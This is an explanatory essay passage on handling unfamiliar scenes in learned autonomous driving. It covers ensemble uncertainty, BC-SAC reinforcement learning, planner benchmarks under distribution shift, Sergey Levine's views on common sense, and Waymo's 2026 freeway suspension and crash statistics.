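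Malinin and colleagues suggest that the future was uncertain in all the scenes, familiar or not, because nobody can be sure where another driver will turn. A new city is also not necessarily difficult, and a model can be right to show low uncertainty on a street in Ann Arbor that resembles one in Moscow. The researchers therefore also measured how much error would remain if a person corrected the most uncertain predictions first. Using five behaviour-cloning models instead of one reduced this measure by 18%. The error before any corrections fell by only 4%, so the ensemble was probably also better at ranking its predictions by how wrong they were. With imitative models, the results depended on how the researchers measured error.

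Another method could detect the shift. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, trained an extra network to predict the second half of a vehicle's observed path from the first half. The car has already recorded the second half, so it can compute the prediction error immediately. Their score measures how strongly that error would push the network's internal values to change. It reached a ROC-AUC of 71% on the Shifts data, compared with 51% to 53% for the RIP models. It was less reliable on another dataset, where unfamiliar paths often produced lower scores than familiar ones.

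Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in ensembles of learned driving planners. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, they trained five versions each of two planners, UniAD and VAD, and tested whether a wide spread in the endpoints of the five planned paths identified plans that would bring the car within a metre of another road user. The ROC-AUC was 60% for UniAD and 63% for VAD. It rose to 82% and 70% when they instead used the share of versions whose plan conflicted with that version's own traffic predictions. This suggests that a general measure of disagreement is a poor substitute for checking directly for collisions, though the test used ordinary nuScenes recordings without a deliberate shift, and the spread of endpoints differs from RIP's variance of log-densities.

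Other evidence supports using uncertainty as a warning. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) used Monte Carlo dropout to estimate the uncertainty of simulated cars trained by driving among copies of themselves. Across 113,000 drives on maps not used in training, the cars failed in 1% of the least uncertain tenth of drives and 15% of the most uncertain tenth. An alarm for the most uncertain tenth would still be false about 85% of the time.

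These cars drove on new maps, but the maps may have closely resembled the training maps. Disagreement can predict errors much less well farther from the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) examined five models that predict the consequences of actions, though not specifically in driving. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 near the training data but 0.03 under random actions, so disagreement was uninformative when a warning would be most useful.

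### When all the models are wrong

An ensemble can detect an error only if its models make different errors. Suppose the invented example had a plan D that goes the wrong way round a roundabout, and all three models scored it −2. RIP-WCM and RIP-MA would both choose it, and AdaRIP would not ask for help because the variance would be zero.

This can happen because the models learn from nearly the same recordings. In the brake-light example, the light would appear in every random sample, and every model could learn to rely on it. Malinin and colleagues argue that models in an ensemble pick up different misleading patterns, and that combining their predictions partly cancels these out. That is plausible when several patterns fit the recordings about equally well, but combining predictions helps much less when one pattern is easier to learn than the others.

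Models can also share parts. Xiong and colleagues retrained only the later stages of each planner, so the five versions of UniAD used the same network to detect other vehicles. If that network misses a cyclist, all five can plan a path through the cyclist's position. Fully separate networks would avoid this problem, but they would still receive the same sensor readings. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) notes that a vehicle hidden from view may cause no disagreement in an ensemble that predicts what the sensors will show next. If the visible traffic is easy to predict, the models can agree closely while a car approaches from behind a parked lorry.

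## Where demonstrations give no guidance: reinforcement learning and common sense

An ensemble can show that its models disagree about an unfamiliar scene, but all of them have learned only from the expert's driving. Reinforcement learning adds a second source of guidance, a numerical reward for each action. The car tries actions, usually in a simulator, and gradually shifts towards those with higher rewards. A collision lowers the reward even if no expert was ever in the same position.

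*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) combined reinforcement learning with imitation. Most of the team worked at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and Levine was the last author. Imitation alone barely distinguishes a path that scrapes a parked car from one that just misses it, because the two paths are almost identical. If a car is trained on reward alone and only has to avoid collisions, it can do well by hardly moving.

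### Adding a reward to imitation

The method, BC-SAC, trains a policy π to maximise

E_π[Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_t)] + λ E_D[log π(a|s)].

Here s is the state of the scene (in the earlier formulas it was a path), and a is an action. The first term is the expected total reward R when the policy drives in the simulator. The factor γ, which was 0.92, makes later rewards count for less, so a penalty ten steps ahead has 43% of the weight of an immediate one. The second term is ordinary behaviour cloning. It is the average log-probability of the expert's actions under the policy, taken over the recorded driving D, and λ sets its weight.

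SAC stands for soft actor-critic, an existing reinforcement learning method with two kinds of network. The critic, Q, estimates how much reward will follow from an action, and the actor chooses the actions. BC-SAC leaves the critic's training unchanged and adds the imitation term to the actor's objective:

E_π[Q(s,a) + H(π(·|s))] + λ E_D[log π(a|s)].

The entropy H is larger when the actor's choices are more varied, so maximizing it keeps the actor trying alternatives. In practice, training alternates between the two goals, with eight reward updates for every imitation update.

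The reward is the sum of two penalties:

- R_collision = min(d − 1, 0), where d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle
- R_off-road = −1 − e, limited to the range from −2 to 0, where e is the distance in metres beyond the edge of the road and is negative while the car is on the road

A car half a metre from a parked van and half a metre inside the edge of the road gets −0.5 for each, or −1 in total. If it keeps at least a metre from both, the penalty is zero. The reward doesn't cover lanes, speed limits or red lights, so the policy has to learn about those from the demonstrations.

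The reward can guide learning where there are no demonstrations because the imitation term is averaged only over recorded states, while the reward term is averaged over every state the policy reaches in simulation. Suppose every recorded driver passed double-parked vans at 1.5 metres, and the half-trained policy passes one at 0.4 metres. The recordings contain no correct action for that position, but the simulator can measure the gap and give a reward of −0.6. The critic learns that steering away leads to a higher reward, and the actor changes accordingly. Imitation still indirectly influences the policy there, since the same network computes the actions in all states.

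Unlike DAgger, this remedy for drift doesn't need an expert to label the car's mistakes. But the learning happens before the car goes on the road, and BC-SAC has no equivalent of RIP's variance for detecting unfamiliar scenes.

### Fewer failures in the hardest scenes

The recordings covered more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, split into ten-second segments. A classifier rated each segment's difficulty by predicting whether one of Waymo's planners would have a collision or near miss in it. Lu and colleagues used difficulty as a substitute for rarity because how far a scene lies outside the training data is hard to measure directly.

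Lu and colleagues compared BC-SAC with plain cloning, with SAC trained on reward alone, and with MGAIL, an imitation method that practises in the simulator and so encounters the results of its own errors. A test counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road at any point. The table shows failure rates for policies trained on the hardest 10% of segments, which they found to be the best training set overall.

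| | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All segments | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC (reward only) | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

The abstract's figure of "over 38%" fewer failures compares BC-SAC with MGAIL in the hardest group. BC-SAC had 55% fewer failures than plain cloning there. That group had about 1,200 test segments, so BC-SAC failed in roughly 31 of them and MGAIL in 51, averaged over three training runs.

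Across all segments, MGAIL failed slightly less often than BC-SAC, though the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. BC-SAC also covered less distance, which gives a car fewer chances to hit something. In a further experiment, a small reward for progress made the car travel considerably farther with little loss of safety, but a large reward made it less safe.

Cutting the training set to a tenth of its size, leaving only the hardest 1% of segments, gave better evidence that reward can make up for missing demonstrations. Cloning's failure rate across all segments rose from 3.64% to 6.85%, while BC-SAC's rose only from 2.81% to 3.38%.

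Even the hardest test scenes came from the same city as the training data, which included other difficult scenes. The policies therefore had to handle kinds of scenes that were rare in the demonstrations, which is easier than handling kinds that never appeared in them.

The simulator also replayed the other road users' recorded movements, so they could not react to the car. Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures of each method. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures and six of MGAIL's, a replayed road user ran into the car after it had left the recorded path. Real drivers might have braked in some of these cases. In another seven of BC-SAC's failures and none of MGAIL's, the car strayed into another lane or merged badly. The reward penalises these errors only if the car gets too close to something.

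This kind of training can correct only mistakes that the simulator can produce and the reward can measure. A flooded street is still a street on the map, so driving into the water would carry no penalty. The simulated drives also start from recorded scenes, so if the recordings contain no roundabouts, the car never practises on one.

### New cities and persistent disturbances

In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five recent planners on both unfamiliar scenes and drift. They did not test BC-SAC, but one of the five, CaRL, was trained with reinforcement learning.

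The planners were developed on data from the United States and Singapore, then tested without further training in 1,182 unfamiliar scenarios from four German cities and San Francisco. These had new road layouts and far more pedestrians and cyclists than the usual test. Drones had recorded the traffic from above, so the scenarios included road users who could have been hidden from a car.

To cause drift, the researchers disturbed the car's acceleration and steering. In one version, the disturbance was independent at each step, so errors tended to cancel out. In the other, it persisted, like a crosswind:

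x_{k+1} = x_k − 2x_kΔt + σ√Δt ε_k.

Here x is the disturbance, Δt is the length of a step, σ is the strength of the noise, and ε is a new random number. About 37% of a disturbance remains after half a second, which is long enough to push the car off course.

The table gives scores out of 100 for driving with replayed traffic. The scores combine progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. A serious violation, such as a collision that is the car's fault, reduces a scenario's score to zero.

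| Planner | Familiar cities | Familiar cities, strong persistent disturbance | New cities | New-city scenarios without an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (fixed rules) | 92.8 | 70.5 | 48.1 | 89.3% |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.3 | 42.7 | 34.0 | 86.0% |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.9 | 52.9 | 37.5 | 78.9% |
| PLUTO (imitation refined by rules) | 92.9 | 63.4 | 36.7 | 89.0% |
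| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93.9 | 87.1 | 72.6 | 89.3% |

The recorded human drivers scored 96.4 in the familiar cities and 90.7 in the new ones. The planners' scores are close together in the familiar cities, so the usual test there would hardly have shown how differently they perform under distribution shift.

The disturbance lowered CaRL's score by 7 points and the imitation planners' scores by between 29 and 42. Canevaro and colleagues attribute CaRL's resilience to its training, in which it learns to recover after random exploration takes the car off course. The imitation planners had also trained on artificially displaced positions, but that helped them much less.

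CaRL scored higher in the new cities mainly because it made more progress. It covered 83% of the human driver's distance, compared with 50% for the rule-based planner and 39% for PLUTO. But it avoided at-fault collisions no more often than the rule-based planner and hardly more often than PLUTO. When the other vehicles could react, CaRL caused a collision in about 16% of scenarios and the rule-based planner in 10%.

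CaRL's reward also closely matches the benchmark's score, which gives it an advantage over planners that learned to copy people. Because the test included only one reinforcement learning planner, Canevaro and colleagues could not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of practice in the simulator.

### Reasonable guesses about unseen situations

Levine has suggested another source of guidance for situations missing from both the demonstrations and the simulator. In September 2025, he told Dwarkesh Patel in the *Dwarkesh Podcast* episode *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* that driving is hard to learn by trial and error because "the mistakes themselves have significant ramifications". A child can wash dishes without constant supervision and learn from breaking one, but no sensible parent would let a teenager learn to drive alone.

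Common sense could replace some of that experience. Levine uses the term for the ability to make reasonable guesses about what might happen without first having to make the mistake. He said that five years earlier, researchers had basically no idea how to give a machine this ability. Now they can query large language models and vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Levine's example was asking what will happen to someone who walks past a sign warning of a slippery floor. The models "will not give you expert behavior", he added, but their guesses will be reasonable.

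In a 2026 interview on the *Peterman Pod*, Levine applied the idea to driving. A driver who comes across a fire truck and traffic cones for the first time may not know the best response but knows to slow down. Levine said the field had yet to demonstrate a practical way to give robots this kind of knowledge, and that doing so would be a major step.

Levine proposed in 2019 that a learned driving system keep to familiar states. Common sense could still help when no familiar state is within reach. It could also add information that an ensemble lacks, because a model trained on text about fire trucks has information that isn't in the driving recordings.

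A reasonable guess can still be wrong. In the same interview, Levine described a robot that was supposed to put away kitchen utensils. It could not open the drawer, so it opened the oven next to it and started putting them in there. He compared this to a child's mistake and found it encouraging that the robot's errors had begun to make sense. Someone can take the utensils out of the oven, but there may be no time to correct an equally understandable driving error at 100 km/h.

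Slowing down is not always safe either. In one example from *Imitation Is Not Enough*, the reward-only driver slows down in an intersection and another vehicle hits it from behind. The replayed vehicle could not brake, but a real driver might not have braked in time either. To show that common sense makes driving safer, researchers would have to test the same car with and without such a model in scenes that neither version had trained on.

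### Deploying, observing and adjusting

In the 2026 interview, Levine also praised Waymo for confronting rare events directly. He recalled that some researchers in the 1990s had hoped to avoid the hard problems by putting magnetic sensors along highways. Even if such a system worked 99% of the time, a piece of rubbish or a person stepping into the road could make it fail. In Levine's view, Waymo made progress by taking its cars to the "very messy" streets of San Francisco.

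When asked about AI safety, Levine described Physical Intelligence's philosophy as "empirical experimentation". The company would put its technology into the world, see what goes right and wrong, and adjust. He acknowledged that this was not a very satisfying answer, but said the problems also depend on how society responds, which is very hard to anticipate.

A good argument for this approach is that a simulator contains only the hazards somebody thought to include. But deployment exposes the public to the failures it is meant to reveal, and pedestrians and road workers have not agreed to take part. This objection is stronger for cars than for most robots. Levine himself called driving more safety-critical, because a robot that drops a fragile object does much less harm than a car that hits somebody. Robotics companies can also begin with tasks and places where mistakes matter less. Levine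 was explaining his own company's approach to robots, so it would be unfair to read his answer as a safety policy for cars.

Waymo's difficulties on freeways show how hard it can be to adjust. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones in May 2026, and restrictions and corrective actions followed. In November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which the highway patrol holds back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11, until the company could show it had fixed the problem.

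Waymo then stopped its freeway service everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. According to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, it was the second such halt of the year.

These events show that finding a failure in use does not guarantee that the first correction will work. Construction workers were exposed to the hazard again, and it took a regulator's order to keep the cars off California's freeways. The events are not evidence against BC-SAC or any other particular method, because they do not show which part of Waymo's software failed, and *Imitation Is Not Enough* describes a research experiment in simulation.

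Waymo's overall crash record is much better than human drivers'. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark, or 841 fewer. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) gives the distance as 271 million driverless miles. By these figures, Waymo had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent study covering roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer for Waymo.

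If those comparisons are sound, keeping the cars off city streets until they can handle every rare event would also lead to injuries. That is a strong reply to the general objection to deployment, but it does not settle whether the cars were ready for freeway construction zones. An earlier edition of Waymo's comparison used human crash rates for surface streets, which are a poor guide to freeway safety. Crash counts also leave out a car that enters a closure without hitting anyone, even if it comes very close to workers.
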